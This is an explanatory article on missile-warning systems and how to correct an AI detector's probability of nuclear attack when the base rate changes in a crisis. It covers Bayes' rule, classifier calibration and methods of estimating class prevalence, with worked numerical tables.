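# Adjusting the probability of nuclear attack when the base rate changes in a crisis

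## Missile warning, base rates and the probability of attack

Missile warning is the detection of ballistic missiles soon enough after launch for a government to protect its forces and decide on a response before the warheads land. In the United States, infrared satellites and ground radars supply the data, and officers at military command posts judge whether an attack has begun. Nearly everything the sensors detect has an explanation other than an attack. The probability that a particular warning is real therefore depends on both the sensor data and the base rate, which is the share of evaluated warning events that are real attacks.

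The base rate of missile attack changes with circumstances. An attack is very improbable in a quiet year and less improbable during a confrontation between nuclear powers, though nobody can say exactly how much less. Any detector that reports a probability of attack relies on an assumed base rate, whether or not its designers chose one deliberately. A detector that assumes a peacetime rate will understate the danger in a crisis, and one that assumes a crisis rate will overstate it the rest of the time.

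### The US warning chain

Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated a run of false alerts for the Senate Armed Services Committee. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), gives a detailed public description of the American system, which it divides into sensors, the computers and communication links that carry their data, and command posts.

Shortly after a missile is launched, satellites detect the infrared radiation from its burning motor, and the system compares this signature with those of missiles it has observed before. Radars on the ground then track the missile itself. In 1980, the coastal PAVE PAWS radars would have detected submarine-launched missiles within minutes, and the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System radars would have detected intercontinental missiles several minutes after that. An intercontinental missile takes about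 30 minutes to arrive, and one fired from a submarine can take less.

Dual phenomenology means confirming a launch with two types of sensor that rely on different physical effects. It is useful because the two types fail in different ways. Infrared satellites must be sensitive enough not to miss a launch, so they also pick up events in the atmosphere and on the Earth's surface that can resemble a rocket motor. A hot spot on the ground, however, will not appear on radar as an object flying towards North America.

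The data went to four command posts: the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US-Canadian command in Colorado; the Strategic Air Command, which then controlled the bombers; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and an alternate centre in Maryland. The satellites and PAVE PAWS sent data directly to all four. The other sensors sent data only to NORAD, which analysed it and passed on the results. For a submarine attack, each of the other three posts could therefore compare its own computation from the direct data with NORAD's. In June 1980, a mismatch between the two helped officers to recognise a false alert.

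Albon (2026) reported in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* that the Space Force had retired the last two satellites of the Defense Support Program, which had provided infrared warning since 1970. A newer generation, the Space-Based Infrared System, remains in use. The Pentagon is also developing a much larger constellation to detect and track missiles, but the Government Accountability Office, the auditor for Congress, warned in *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026) that the constellation may arrive later than planned.

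### From a display to the president

When the data look threatening, or merely ambiguous, the command posts confer. Hart and Goldwater described three levels of conference.

A missile display conference connects the duty officers at the four posts. Most of these conferences are routine, and some follow only a change in a sensor's position. Only 147 of the thousands held in 1979 and the first half of 1980 dealt with possible threats to North America. A conference ends when the commander of NORAD judges whether the data show a threat.

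If the commander sees a possible threat, a threat assessment conference follows. It brings in more senior people, including the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who determine the nature of the threat and order first steps to help the forces survive, such as launching an airborne command post. The last level, a missile attack conference, brings in all senior personnel, including the president. Nobody had convened one by the time the senators reported.

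Later authors have given simpler rules for moving up these levels. In the mathematical model in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013), an indication from one sensor system prompts a missile display conference, and corroboration by a second prompts a threat assessment conference. NORAD then declares high or low confidence that the attack is real, and high confidence leads to a missile attack conference and a briefing for the president and the secretary of defense. This is a simplification, because two of the four threat assessment conferences of 1979 and 1980 arose from faults in NORAD's computers, without any indication from a sensor.

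Everything so far concerns tactical warning, which is notice from sensors that an attack has begun and leaves only minutes to respond. Strategic warning is notice, mainly from intelligence, that an attack may be coming. Examples include submarines leaving port in unusual numbers or an intercepted order. Strategic warning can arrive days ahead, but it rarely establishes whether an attack will happen.

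Those minutes matter most to a government that intends to fire its own missiles before it loses them. Launch under attack means launching after sensors report an attack but before the incoming warheads disable the force. Authors often use launch on warning as a synonym, but Barrett and colleagues distinguish the two. In their usage, launch on warning requires an indication from only one family of sensors, satellites or radar, while launch under attack requires both. Waiting for the second family filters out more false alarms but uses up time leaders need for the decision. They may have up to half an hour for an intercontinental missile, or effectively none for a missile fired from a nearby submarine.

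Barrett and colleagues assume that the United States and Russia follow the two-sensor rule in calm periods and the one-sensor rule in a crisis. They acknowledge that analysts dispute whether and when either country has adopted either rule, and that planners may deliberately encourage some of the uncertainty. If the assumption is right, a crisis both makes an attack more probable and reduces the sensor evidence that leaders wait for.

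### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule is the standard way to combine what one believed before with what the evidence adds. It is simplest in odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 1 to 4. The rule is then a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior is the probability of an event before considering the evidence, and the posterior is its probability afterwards. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence. For missile warning, it is the probability of the sensor data if there is an attack, divided by their probability if there is none.

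A bank's fraud alarm illustrates the rule. Suppose that one card payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, and that the bank's software flags 90% of fraudulent payments and 1% of honest ones. A flag is 90 times as likely for a fraudulent payment as for an honest one, so the likelihood ratio is 90. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 999 by 90 gives posterior odds of 90 to 999, or about 1 to 11, a probability of roughly 8%. Counting payments gives the same answer. Of 100,000 payments, the software flags 90 of the 100 fraudulent ones and 999 of the 99,900 honest ones, so 90 of the 1,089 flags, or about 8%, are correct.

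Now suppose that thieves steal a shop's customer records, and that one payment in 50 on the affected cards is fraudulent. The software's likelihood ratio is still 90, but the prior odds have risen to 1 to 49. The posterior odds are 90 to 49, so a flagged payment now has about a 65% probability of being fraudulent, up from 8% the week before.

The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of ignoring the prior and treating a detector's accuracy as the probability that its alarm is true. Most alarms are true only if the detector's likelihood ratio exceeds the odds against the event, and those odds are very long for a rare event. Software that catches 90% of fraud and wrongly flags 1% of honest payments has a likelihood ratio of 90, so most of its flags are right only if there are fewer than 90 honest payments for each fraudulent one.

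*Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023) reported that US Space Force personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. That implies about five real events a month, none of which has been a nuclear attack on the United States. The article also described a machine-learning filter that, in a trial, removed 80% of the false tracks and none of the real ones. At those rates, a track that passes the filter has a likelihood ratio of 5, because every real track passes and only a fifth of the false ones do. The filter is very useful, but prior odds of 1 to 1,200 become only 1 to 240, so more than 99% of the remaining tracks are still false.

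The odds of a nuclear attack are lower by orders of magnitude. Suppose, for illustration, that one attack occurred in a century of tracking at the present rate. That would be one event in nearly eight million, so the sensor evidence would need a likelihood ratio of about eight million to make an attack as probable as not. This figure depends heavily on the stage of the warning process at which one starts counting. By the time officers have discarded the obvious errors and convened a threat assessment conference, far fewer events remain, so the base rate of attack among them is higher.

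Dual phenomenology is the main way of reaching likelihood ratios of that size. If satellites and radar err independently, their likelihood ratios multiply, so two sensors with ratios of 1,000 each have a combined ratio of a million. Turner's *Remarks on Warning System Specifications and Structures* (1969), a study for the Pentagon's research agency, analysed how to combine several warning systems and how doing so affects false-warning rates and warning times. The ratios can't be multiplied this way when one fault affects both sensors' data. Lin's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* gives the example of a training tape that someone loaded into a live warning computer in November 1979. A realistic tape supplies all the sensor data that a real attack would produce, so recognising the error required information from outside the sensors. Lin argues that an AI system integrating those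 data would almost certainly have concluded that the attack was real.

### What machine learning does in missile warning now

Machine learning is software that learns patterns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. The best evidence of it in a working US warning system comes from a contractor. On 23 September 2025, a Space Force warning squadron in Colorado accepted new software for processing satellite data, part of the FORGE programme. SciTec (2025), which developed the software, said that it had "AI/ML throughout the stack" and that the system could now detect stealthier threats sooner. Space Operations Command and Space Systems Command, the parts of the Space Force that use and buy the software, confirmed the delivery and praised its accuracy but did not mention AI. Machine learning is therefore probably used on live infrared data, though this relies on the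 vendor's claim. What it does there, and whether it assigns a probability to anything, is not public.

The filter that Sodders described is a less certain case. Northrop Grumman, the defence company developing it, trained it on archived real and false tracks from the Space-Based Infrared System. It uses features such as speed and altitude to tell a missile from a false track. Sodders gave early 2025 as the date for operational acceptance, and Reim also reported in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* that operational use would start that year. There is no public confirmation that it did.

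Claims about the filter's performance also vary. It reportedly cut false tracks by 80% in the trial, but Northrop Grumman's *Ground Systems* page advertises a 70% cut. More importantly, the filter reportedly lost no real events among more than 100,000 tracks, but Sodders did not say what share of those tracks were real. If the share matched daily operations, only about 83 were real, and losing none of 83 is statistically compatible with a filter that loses up to 3 or 4% of real missiles. Much depends on what happens to doubtful tracks. Sodders wrote of reducing the false events that operators see, but John Stengel, a director at Northrop Grumman, told the defence news outlet C4ISRNET that the software would mark a doubtful track and still show it to the operator, who would decide. If so, a person could still catch the filter's mistakes.

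A more ambitious system has been requested but not built. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that looks for commercial technology, invited companies to propose software that would fuse radar, satellite imagery, video and classified intelligence reports. The project, called *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, is meant to display results within five seconds of receiving data and produce "confidence-scored alerts" for human analysts or automated workflows. Its description covers space and missile threats in general and does not mention nuclear attack. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) places the project in the context of missile defence, where operators have to decide quickly how to use scarce interceptors. A confidence score can be treated as a probability only if it is calibrated, so that, for example,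 events given 10% happen about 10% of the time.

Two arms-control organisations assessed the wider use of AI in nuclear systems that autumn. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* argued that AI is already beginning to enter parts of the nuclear enterprise, through uses such as intelligence analysis and decision support, and that governments understand the risks poorly. Its examples do not include the warning sensors themselves. At the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, described present early warning as semi-automated, with human operators still interpreting the data. Agahi expects AI to be good at detecting launches and spotting faulty sensors, but doubts that it can judge whether a launch is a genuine threat, because that requires understanding the political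 and military context. In a Bayesian estimate, much of that context belongs in the prior.

No public source documents a fielded detector that gives a probability of nuclear attack. Secrecy limits what we can infer from this. Lin noted in 2025 that the public does not know how any country uses AI for any specific purpose in nuclear command and control. The nearest documented equivalent is NORAD's declaration of high or low confidence. Bayes' rule applies to that judgement too, although an officer's prior is harder to inspect than a program's.

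## Replacing the base rate built into a detector's output

An officer's prior is difficult to inspect, but a machine-learning detector's prior comes from a few choices that its developers made and may have written down. Anyone who knows those choices can replace the old base rate in the detector's output with a new one using one subtraction and one addition, without the sensor data or retraining.

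A hypothetical detector evaluates possible missile attacks. Its developers trained it on data in which half of the events were simulated attacks, and for a particular event, it reports a 99.9% probability of attack. That probability would be correct if half of all warning events were attacks. In an ordinary year or a crisis, the correct probability depends on the base rate at the time. The detector's output and the chances of attack used below are assumed, while the number of harmless warning events comes from Hart and Goldwater's report.

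### How the base rate gets into the output

A classifier is a program that sorts examples into classes, in this case attacks and harmless events. Training adjusts the program until its probabilities fit a set of labelled examples as closely as possible. Suppose a pattern of heat and movement appears in 10% of attacks and 1% of harmless events. In a training set with 1,000 of each, 100 attacks and 10 harmless events show the pattern, so the best-fitting probability of attack is 91%. If the developers include 100,000 harmless events instead, 1,000 show the pattern, and the best-fitting probability drops to 9%. The pattern is equally strong evidence in both cases, and the probability drops only because attacks are a smaller share of the training data.

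*Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) advises developers of medical models to train on the original data, with its natural share of cases, whenever possible. Developers of nuclear attack detectors cannot follow this advice, because the archives contain no examples of an attack. They have to simulate attacks, and they choose how many to include.

When one class is very rare, a classifier can achieve high accuracy by never predicting it, so many developers change the proportions to balance the data before training. They may discard common examples (undersampling), duplicate rare ones (oversampling), or generate artificial rare examples that lie between real ones (SMOTE). According to *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of SMOTE, a classifier trained on balanced data learns the wrong base rate and overstates the probability of the rare class. Users may get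 no warning of this, since none of the 71 empirical studies in the review reported a measure of calibration.

Developers can also leave the data alone and use class weights, which make each error on a rare example count for more during training. Counting every attack 100 times should have the same effect as including 100 copies of it, which multiplies the reported odds by 100, but the actual effect depends on the type of model. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) used five public datasets to test two methods that combine many decision trees. Class weights raised the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies only from 0.052 to 0.058. One likely reason is that some of these trees keep splitting the data until each final group contains a single class, and weights make no difference within such a group.

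The last source of a base rate is the data used for calibration. Many developers pass a classifier's raw scores through a curve fitted to labelled data held back from training, so that the final probabilities match the frequencies in those data. The output then has the base rate of the held-back data, whatever the share of attacks in the training data. If the developers trained a detector on data with 50% attacks and calibrated it on data with 5%, the rate to remove is 5%.

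*Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) shows that this kind of calibration degrades when the class shares change. The paper corrects for this by weighting the calibration examples by the ratio of each class's new share to its old one. The ratio is defined only if the old data contain every class. A detector calibrated only on real warning events, none of which was an attack, would have a built-in attack rate of zero, and no later correction could recover a probability of attack from it.

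### Removing the old rate and adding the new one

The correction follows from Bayes' rule in odds form. For the conditions in which the developers trained or calibrated the detector, the rule gives:

reported odds = likelihood ratio × odds of the old prior

For the conditions in which someone now uses it, the rule gives:

corrected odds = likelihood ratio × odds of the new prior

The likelihood ratio is the same in both lines if attacks and harmless events still produce the same sensor data as before, and only their frequencies have changed. This is the assumption of label shift, and whether it holds in a crisis needs separate checking. If it does, dividing the reported odds by the odds of the old prior gives the likelihood ratio, which can then go into the second line:

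corrected odds = reported odds ÷ odds of the old prior × odds of the new prior

Logarithms turn the division and multiplication into subtraction and addition:

**new log-odds = reported log-odds − log-odds of the old prior + log-odds of the new prior**

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. They are negative for probabilities below 50%, 0 at 50%, about 2.2 at 90%, 4.6 at 99% and 6.9 at 99.9%.

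Sipka, Sulc and Matas (2021), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation*, derive the same result for a fixed classifier with any number of classes. Their derivation shows why the user does not need the sensor data. Bayes' rule includes the overall probability of the observed data, which would be very hard to estimate, but this term is the same for every class and cancels out. They also consider retraining the classifier on data with the new class proportions, but note that this must be repeated for every new prior.

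The hypothetical detector's old prior is one half. Its log-odds are zero, so there is nothing to subtract, and reported odds of 999 to 1 mean a likelihood ratio of 999. If the developers had used 10% attacks, the old prior odds would have been 1 to 9, and the same report of 99.9% would have meant a likelihood ratio of 8,991. Two detectors can therefore report the same probability from evidence of very different strength, and a user who doesn't know their built-in base rates can't tell which had the stronger evidence.

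Political scientists use this correction in the study of war. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, describe a dataset of 303,814 observations, each a pair of countries in one year since the Second World War. Only 1,042, or 0.34%, were at war. Since the wars hold most of the information, King and Zeng recommend collecting data on all of them but only a small random sample of the peaceful pairs, then correcting the model with the true share of wars. Suppose a researcher collects equal numbers of each, and the resulting model gives one pair a 99% probability of war. The true prior odds are about 1 to 291, so the corrected odds are 99 to 291, a probability of 25%.

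King and Zeng warn against unintended differences between the two samples. Their example is a study that compares liver-cancer patients from one hospital with healthy people from the whole country. The patients also differ in their inclination to seek medical care, and the model may detect that difference instead. Similarly, a detector trained on simulated attacks and archived harmless events may learn to recognise simulated data rather than attacks.

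### Checking the built-in rate

Andersen and colleagues' results provide a test of the formula on real data. The researchers trained models for ten medical prediction tasks, both on the original data and on data balanced in each of the three ways so that half of the training examples were cases. They measured each model's calibration intercept, which is roughly the shift in log-odds that would make its average prediction correct. If balancing has given a model a base rate of one half, the formula predicts an intercept equal to the log-odds of the true share of cases.

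| Task and model | True share of cases | Predicted intercept | After undersampling | After duplicating cases | After SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary artery disease, logistic regression | 11.1% | −2.08 | −2.12 | −2.08 | −2.05 |
| Self-reported diabetes, neural network | 13.9% | −1.82 | −1.83 | −1.71 | −1.47 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes, boosted trees | 4.0% | −3.18 | −3.42 | −3.27 | −1.81 |
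| Death within 48 hours in intensive care, boosted trees | 4.6% | −3.03 | −3.16 | −0.91 | −0.36 |

The prediction is very accurate for logistic regression, the simplest of these models, and fairly accurate for undersampling throughout. It fails badly for the intensive-care model after duplication or SMOTE. A flexible model can probably memorise the duplicated patients, which raises their probabilities more than everyone else's. Assuming a built-in rate of one half for the model with duplicated cases would overcorrect by about 2.1 in log-odds, or a factor of eight in odds. Some other tasks in the study fit the formula less closely, in a few cases because the model was already miscalibrated on the original data.

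Liu applied the formula directly and found the same problem. For boosted trees trained with SMOTE, the correction left the average calibration error essentially unchanged (0.090 before, 0.096 after). Refitting the probabilities to held-back data reduced it to 0.026. Liu hypothesizes that SMOTE's artificial examples change what the rare class looks like as well as how common it is. The intercepts in the table suggest that the outputs had also moved by less than the formula assumes.

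It is therefore safest to calibrate the detector on held-back data with a known share of attacks, and to treat that share as the old prior. A simple check afterwards is whether the average probability the detector gives each class equals the actual share of that class. *Shift Happens* (Heiser, Allikivi and Kull, 2021) calls predictions that meet this condition "adjusted". A detector whose output averages 50% on test data in which 5% of events are attacks does not have a built-in rate of 5%.

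### Which events to count

People usually express the chance of nuclear war per year, but the hypothetical detector evaluates one event at a time, so the new prior must be the probability that a given event is an attack. If an attack would appear as a single event, the prior odds are the expected number of attacks in a period divided by the expected number of harmless events in that period.

Hart and Goldwater count routine missile display conferences separately from those held to evaluate detections that might have threatened North America. There were 1,544 routine conferences and 78 of the other kind in 1979, and 2,159 and 69 in the first half of 1980.

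The example counts only the 78 non-routine conferences because its detector evaluates possible attacks, and officers would have no reason to consult it about routine matters such as a change in a satellite's position. With a 1% chance of attack per year, the prior odds for each event are 0.01 to 78, or 1 to 7,800. Including the routine conferences would make the odds 1 to 162,200.

The harmless events in the count must also resemble those that the developers used in training. A detector might have a likelihood ratio of 999 against mostly routine events that are easy to dismiss. Its ratio would be lower against the 78 harmless events that had already made officers suspicious, so combining the ratio of 999 with the count of 78 would overstate the probability of attack.

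If someone enters the yearly figure of 1% as the prior for a single event, the odds of 1 to 99 multiplied by 999 give about 10 to 1, a probability of 91% instead of the correct 11%. That would be right only if one event in 100 were an attack, which at 78 events a year would mean an attack roughly every 15 months.

Other units are equally valid if the evidence and the prior both use them. Suppose the detector evaluated each hour of the year. The prior odds of attack in a given hour would be much longer, about 1 to 876,000. But fewer than 1 in 100 peaceful hours contain a suspicious event, so finding one would already be evidence of attack, with a likelihood ratio of about 112. Multiplying this by the ratio of 999 for the event itself gives about 112,000, and the posterior probability is again 11%.

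These prior odds are much higher than the one in nearly eight million that follows from Sodders's figures, because those figures include every track before any screening. Counting only threat assessment conferences, of which there were two in 1979, would raise the prior odds further, to 1 to 200. A likelihood ratio of 999 would then give a posterior probability of 83%. This calculation would be valid only if the detector's evidence were new. If officers had called the conference because of the same sensor data, it would count those data twice.

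### The example in an ordinary year and in a crisis

The example uses a 10% chance of attack over a 30-day crisis. The length matches the 30 days US forces spent at heightened alert during the Cuban missile crisis, starting on 22 October 1962 (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler 2013, *Appendix and Supplement*). At the 1979 rate, about 6.4 harmless events would occur in 30 days. This scaling assumes that harmless events occur independently at a steady average rate. Barrett and colleagues make a similar assumption in their main paper, where they model false alarms as Poisson processes.

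| | Ordinary year | 30-day crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of attack in the period (stipulated) | 1% | 10% |
| Harmless events in the period | 78 | 6.4 |
| Prior odds for one event | 1 to 7,800 | 1 to 64 |
| Reported log-odds | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Minus log-odds of the old prior | 0 | 0 |
| Plus log-odds of the new prior | −9.0 | −4.2 |
| Corrected log-odds | −2.1 | 2.7 |
| Posterior probability of attack | 11% | 94% |

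The same report of 99.9% thus means that an attack is improbable in an ordinary year and very probable in the crisis. The assumed chance of attack rises only from 1% to 10%, but the prior odds for each event rise about 120-fold. The greater chance of attack accounts for a factor of 10, and the other factor of 12 arises because the 10% applies to a single month, which has about a twelfth as many harmless events as a year. Changing the 1% to 10% but keeping the yearly count of 78 would give a probability of 56%.

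The number of harmless events per year is uncertain. In the first half of 1980 they occurred at a rate of almost 140 a year, nearly twice the 1979 rate. Barrett and colleagues' appendix gives a range of 43 to 255 conferences a year for 1977 to 1983, which must exclude the routine ones. As the count rises across that range, the posterior falls from 19% to 4% in an ordinary year and from 97% to 83% in the crisis. A crisis might also bring more harmless events than usual, for instance if both sides held more exercises. If the number doubled to about 13 in 30 days, the posterior would be 89%.

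Uncertainty about the chance of attack matters at least as much. Advisers can give a range for that chance, just as Zelig, a statistics package that implements King and Zeng's method, accepts either a single value for the true share of events or a lower and an upper bound. If advisers can agree only that the chance of attack over the 30 days is between 1% and 10%, the posterior is between 61% and 94%. An approximate prior can still be better than the old one. In Heiser and colleagues' experiments, adjusting a model to new class shares usually reduced its errors even when those shares were known only approximately, although the benefit depended on the size of the change and the precision of the estimate.

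### Several harmless explanations

Harmless events, treated so far as one class, have different causes, which become more or less common for different reasons. Of the four threat assessment conferences of 1979 and 1980, one followed the accidental loading of simulated data and another the failure of a computer chip. In the other two cases, sensors detected real objects. In October 1979, a radar on the west coast picked up a rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit and generated a false launch report. In March 1980, Soviet forces fired four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands for training, and one of them led to an unusual prediction of the area under threat.

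With several classes, the correction multiplies each reported probability by the ratio of the new share of that class to its old share. It then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%:

corrected probability of a class = (reported probability × new share ÷ old share) ÷ (sum of the same product over all classes)

Heiser and colleagues call this the Prior Probability Adjuster. With two classes, it is the same as the log-odds formula. The expected number of events in each class can replace that class's new share, because the total cancels out in the rescaling.

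Suppose the hypothetical detector distinguishes four classes, and its training data were half attacks and one-sixth each test launches, space launches and sensor faults. It still gives a 99.9% probability of attack, and divides the remaining 0.1% among the other classes. Hart and Goldwater did not break down the 78 events by cause, so the numbers below are also assumed, for a year in which another country is testing many missiles.

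| Class | Share in training | Reported probability | Expected events in the year | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 1/2 | 99.90% | 0.01 | 8% |
| Test launch | 1/6 | 0.06% | 60 | 84% |
| Space launch | 1/6 | 0.01% | 9 | 2% |
| Sensor fault | 1/6 | 0.03% | 9 | 6% |

The chance of attack and the total of 78 harmless events are the same as before, but the posterior has fallen from 11% to 8% because test launches, the detector's leading alternative to an attack, are unusually common that year. If the country instead almost stopped testing, with 6 test launches and 36 events in each of the other harmless classes, the posterior would rise to 16%. The two-class formula doesn't account for these changes because it keeps the mix of harmless events the same as in training.

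The longer version needs an estimate of each class's frequency and a separate probability from the detector for each class. Some of the records needed to estimate these frequencies may not exist. NORAD representatives told Hart and Goldwater that computers or communications equipment might transmit false information two or three times a year, but nobody had kept a record of these incidents before June 1980.

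### Errors in the detector's calibration

Any error in the reported log-odds carries over unchanged to the corrected log-odds, whatever the two priors are. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, therefore require the original score to be meaningful as a probability before it is adjusted. They add that developers of medical models often deliberately train on more balanced data than the models will encounter in use.

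The same error in log-odds can change the probability by very different amounts. The table shows what happens if the true likelihood ratio is ten times lower or higher than 999.

| True likelihood ratio | Probability if half of events are attacks | Ordinary year | 30-day crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9 | 99.0% | 1.3% | 61% |
| 999 | 99.9% | 11% | 94% |
| 9,990 | 99.99% | 56% | 99.4% |

On the developers' own balanced data, the probability of attack differs by only about one percentage point across the three cases. In an ordinary year, it ranges from very low to more than 50%. In the crisis, overestimating the strength of the evidence tenfold turns a true 61% into an apparent 94%. Overestimating the prior chance of attack tenfold would have the same effect, so a dispute over the detector's accuracy can matter as much as one over the political situation.

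Standard measures of calibration would probably miss such an error. Liu's main measure sorts predictions into ten equal ranges and averages the gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Every output from 90% to 100% falls into the same range, although the likelihood ratios for a balanced detector run from 9 to infinity. A detector that reports 99.9% when the right answer is 99.0% has a gap of 0.009, which is smaller than the average error of 0.021 for the best method in Liu's comparison.

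Overconfidence is a common cause of large errors at the extremes. Statisticians measure it with the calibration slope, which is 1 for a well-calibrated model and below 1 for one whose predictions are too extreme. A slope of two-thirds means the true log-odds are about two-thirds of the reported ones. For a balanced detector that reports 99.9%, this reduces the likelihood ratio from 999 to 100, which is the tenfold error in the table. Slopes this low are not unusual. Andersen and colleagues measured 0.66 for the intensive-care model with duplicated cases and 0.62 for the neural network trained with SMOTE.

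Sipka and colleagues note that neural networks tend to be overconfident because they fit their training data too closely. The usual remedy, temperature scaling, divides all the network's log-scale scores by one constant. This corrects the general overconfidence, but it can leave the probabilities of some classes systematically too high, and the prior correction would carry that bias into the adjusted probabilities. Sipka and colleagues describe a version that also adds a separate constant for each class, which other researchers found to work better when the prior is changed afterward.

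As Flores and colleagues point out, a decision that depends on one threshold requires a detector to be calibrated only around that threshold. If the base rate may vary, the threshold varies with it, and the detector must be calibrated over the corresponding range of outputs. In the example, an attack becomes as probable as not at a likelihood ratio of 7,800 in the ordinary year and 64 in the crisis. For a detector trained on data in which half the cases are attacks, these ratios correspond to outputs of 99.99% and 98.5%. The outputs that need the most careful testing therefore lie within a band of about one and a half percentage points at the top of the scale.

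Real events can supply only a little of that testing. Suppose that every attack would produce a report of at least 99.9%. A likelihood ratio of 999 for such reports would then mean that about one harmless event in 1,000 also produces one. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than this, the developers would need about 3,000 harmless events without such a report. At 78 events a year, that would take about 38 years. After one year without a false report, they could support a likelihood ratio of only about 26 with the same confidence.

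## Estimating the new base rate from incoming data

The correction formula needs the new base rate, which the example has so far assumed. Developers in other fields often have no outside figure for it, so they estimate it from the classifier's outputs on new, unlabelled data. Researchers call this quantification. It works well when there are hundreds of new examples and every class is fairly common, but it fails for nuclear attacks because one false alert can account for almost the entire estimate.

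### Two ways to estimate a base rate

Suppose a clinic has a flu classifier that flags 90% of patients with flu and 10% of patients without it. During an outbreak, it flags 260 of 1,000 new patients. The share with flu differs from the 26% flagged because some flags are wrong and some cases go unflagged. If the true share is x, the classifier should flag 0.9x + 0.1(1 − x) of the patients. Setting this equal to 0.26 gives x = 20%.

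The confusion-matrix method estimates the new base rate by counting how often a classifier predicts each class in the new data and correcting for its error rates. A confusion matrix is a table, measured on labelled data, of how often the classifier assigns members of each true class to each predicted class. Under label shift, these rates stay the same when the class shares change. With more than two classes, there is one equation per class, and solving them usually means inverting the matrix. The method uses the classifier's error rates, not its predicted probabilities, so it can work even if those probabilities are badly calibrated.

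Lipton, Wang and Smola popularized the method in machine learning in 2018 under the name black box shift estimation (BBSE). *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) describes BBSE as a rediscovery of an older technique. BBSE solves directly for the ratio of each class's new share to its old share, which the correction formula uses.

The equations can have impossible solutions. If the clinic's classifier flagged only 50 of the 1,000 patients, the estimated share with flu would be −6%. Sipka and colleagues found that negative estimates were common in practice. They instead proposed choosing, from shares between 0 and 100%, the ones that make the observed counts most probable.

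The other classic method is expectation-maximisation (EM), which Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, applied to this problem in 2002. It has four steps:

1. Start with a trial base rate, usually the one in the training data.
2. Correct every output for the trial rate, using the formula for a known prior.
3. Average the corrected probabilities, and take the average as the new trial rate.
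4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the rate stops changing.

If half of the clinic's training patients had flu, the classifier gives each flagged patient a 90% probability of flu and everyone else 10%. Starting from 50%, the trial rates are 31%, 24%, 22% and 21%, and they settle at 20%, the same answer as before. EM finds the maximum-likelihood estimate, the base rate that makes the new data most probable.

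### What newer methods add

EM uses the classifier's probabilities as well as its decisions, so it can use more information than a count of flags, but poor calibration harms it more. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, measured the effect on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. They used 2,500 labelled images for calibration and drew test sets from a pool of 30,000, with some classes almost absent. The mean squared error of EM's estimated share ratios was 0.0141 without calibration and 0.0009 with the best calibration method. The error of a more stable variant of BBSE fell only from 0.0053 to 0.0041. The paper's new method, LEIP, had an error of 0.0008. It treats the classifier's most confident predictions as correct, then updates the base rate after each remaining prediction.

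They also found that when some classes were almost absent, correcting the outputs for the new class shares slightly raised overall accuracy but substantially lowered average recall. Recall is the share of a class's members that the classifier finds, so in missile warning, recall for the rare class is the share of attacks detected.

*Geometry-Aware Bayesian Quantification via Compositional Data Analysis* (Moreo, González and del Coz, 2026) reports a broader comparison on 42 datasets, with 500 test samples of 100 to 2,000 items from each. Among six methods, the paper's own, which models the whole distribution of outputs for each class, had the best average rank at 1.9, followed by EM at 2.5. BBSE had an average rank of 4.1.

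Measuring the uncertainty of an estimate has proved harder. Moreo and colleagues tested intervals meant to contain all of the true shares 95% of the time. On average, a Bayesian version of BBSE missed that target by 13 percentage points, and a Bayesian version of EM by 25. *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints* (Li, Han and Ma, 2026) calculates the full range of share ratios consistent with the measured error rates and counts. If the labelled data contain no examples of a class, the paper's inequalities place no upper limit on that class's ratio.

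Some methods add a prior, which specifies how plausible each base rate is before anyone sees the new data. The prior is usually a Dirichlet distribution, which can act like imaginary past events added to the real counts. Moreo and colleagues found that a prior helped most when some classes were nearly absent. *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (Igiraneza, Fraser and Hinch, 2025) presents a Bayesian method for two classes that, by default, treats every base rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. With a fairly accurate classifier, its intervals were narrower than EM's in most tests and still contained the true base rate often enough.

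All of these methods process a batch of data at once, but a warning system would receive events one at a time. *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) points out that the base rate may also keep changing. Online methods, which date from about 2021, update the estimate after each new example or small group. Larger update steps let the estimate adapt faster but make it noisier or less accurate.

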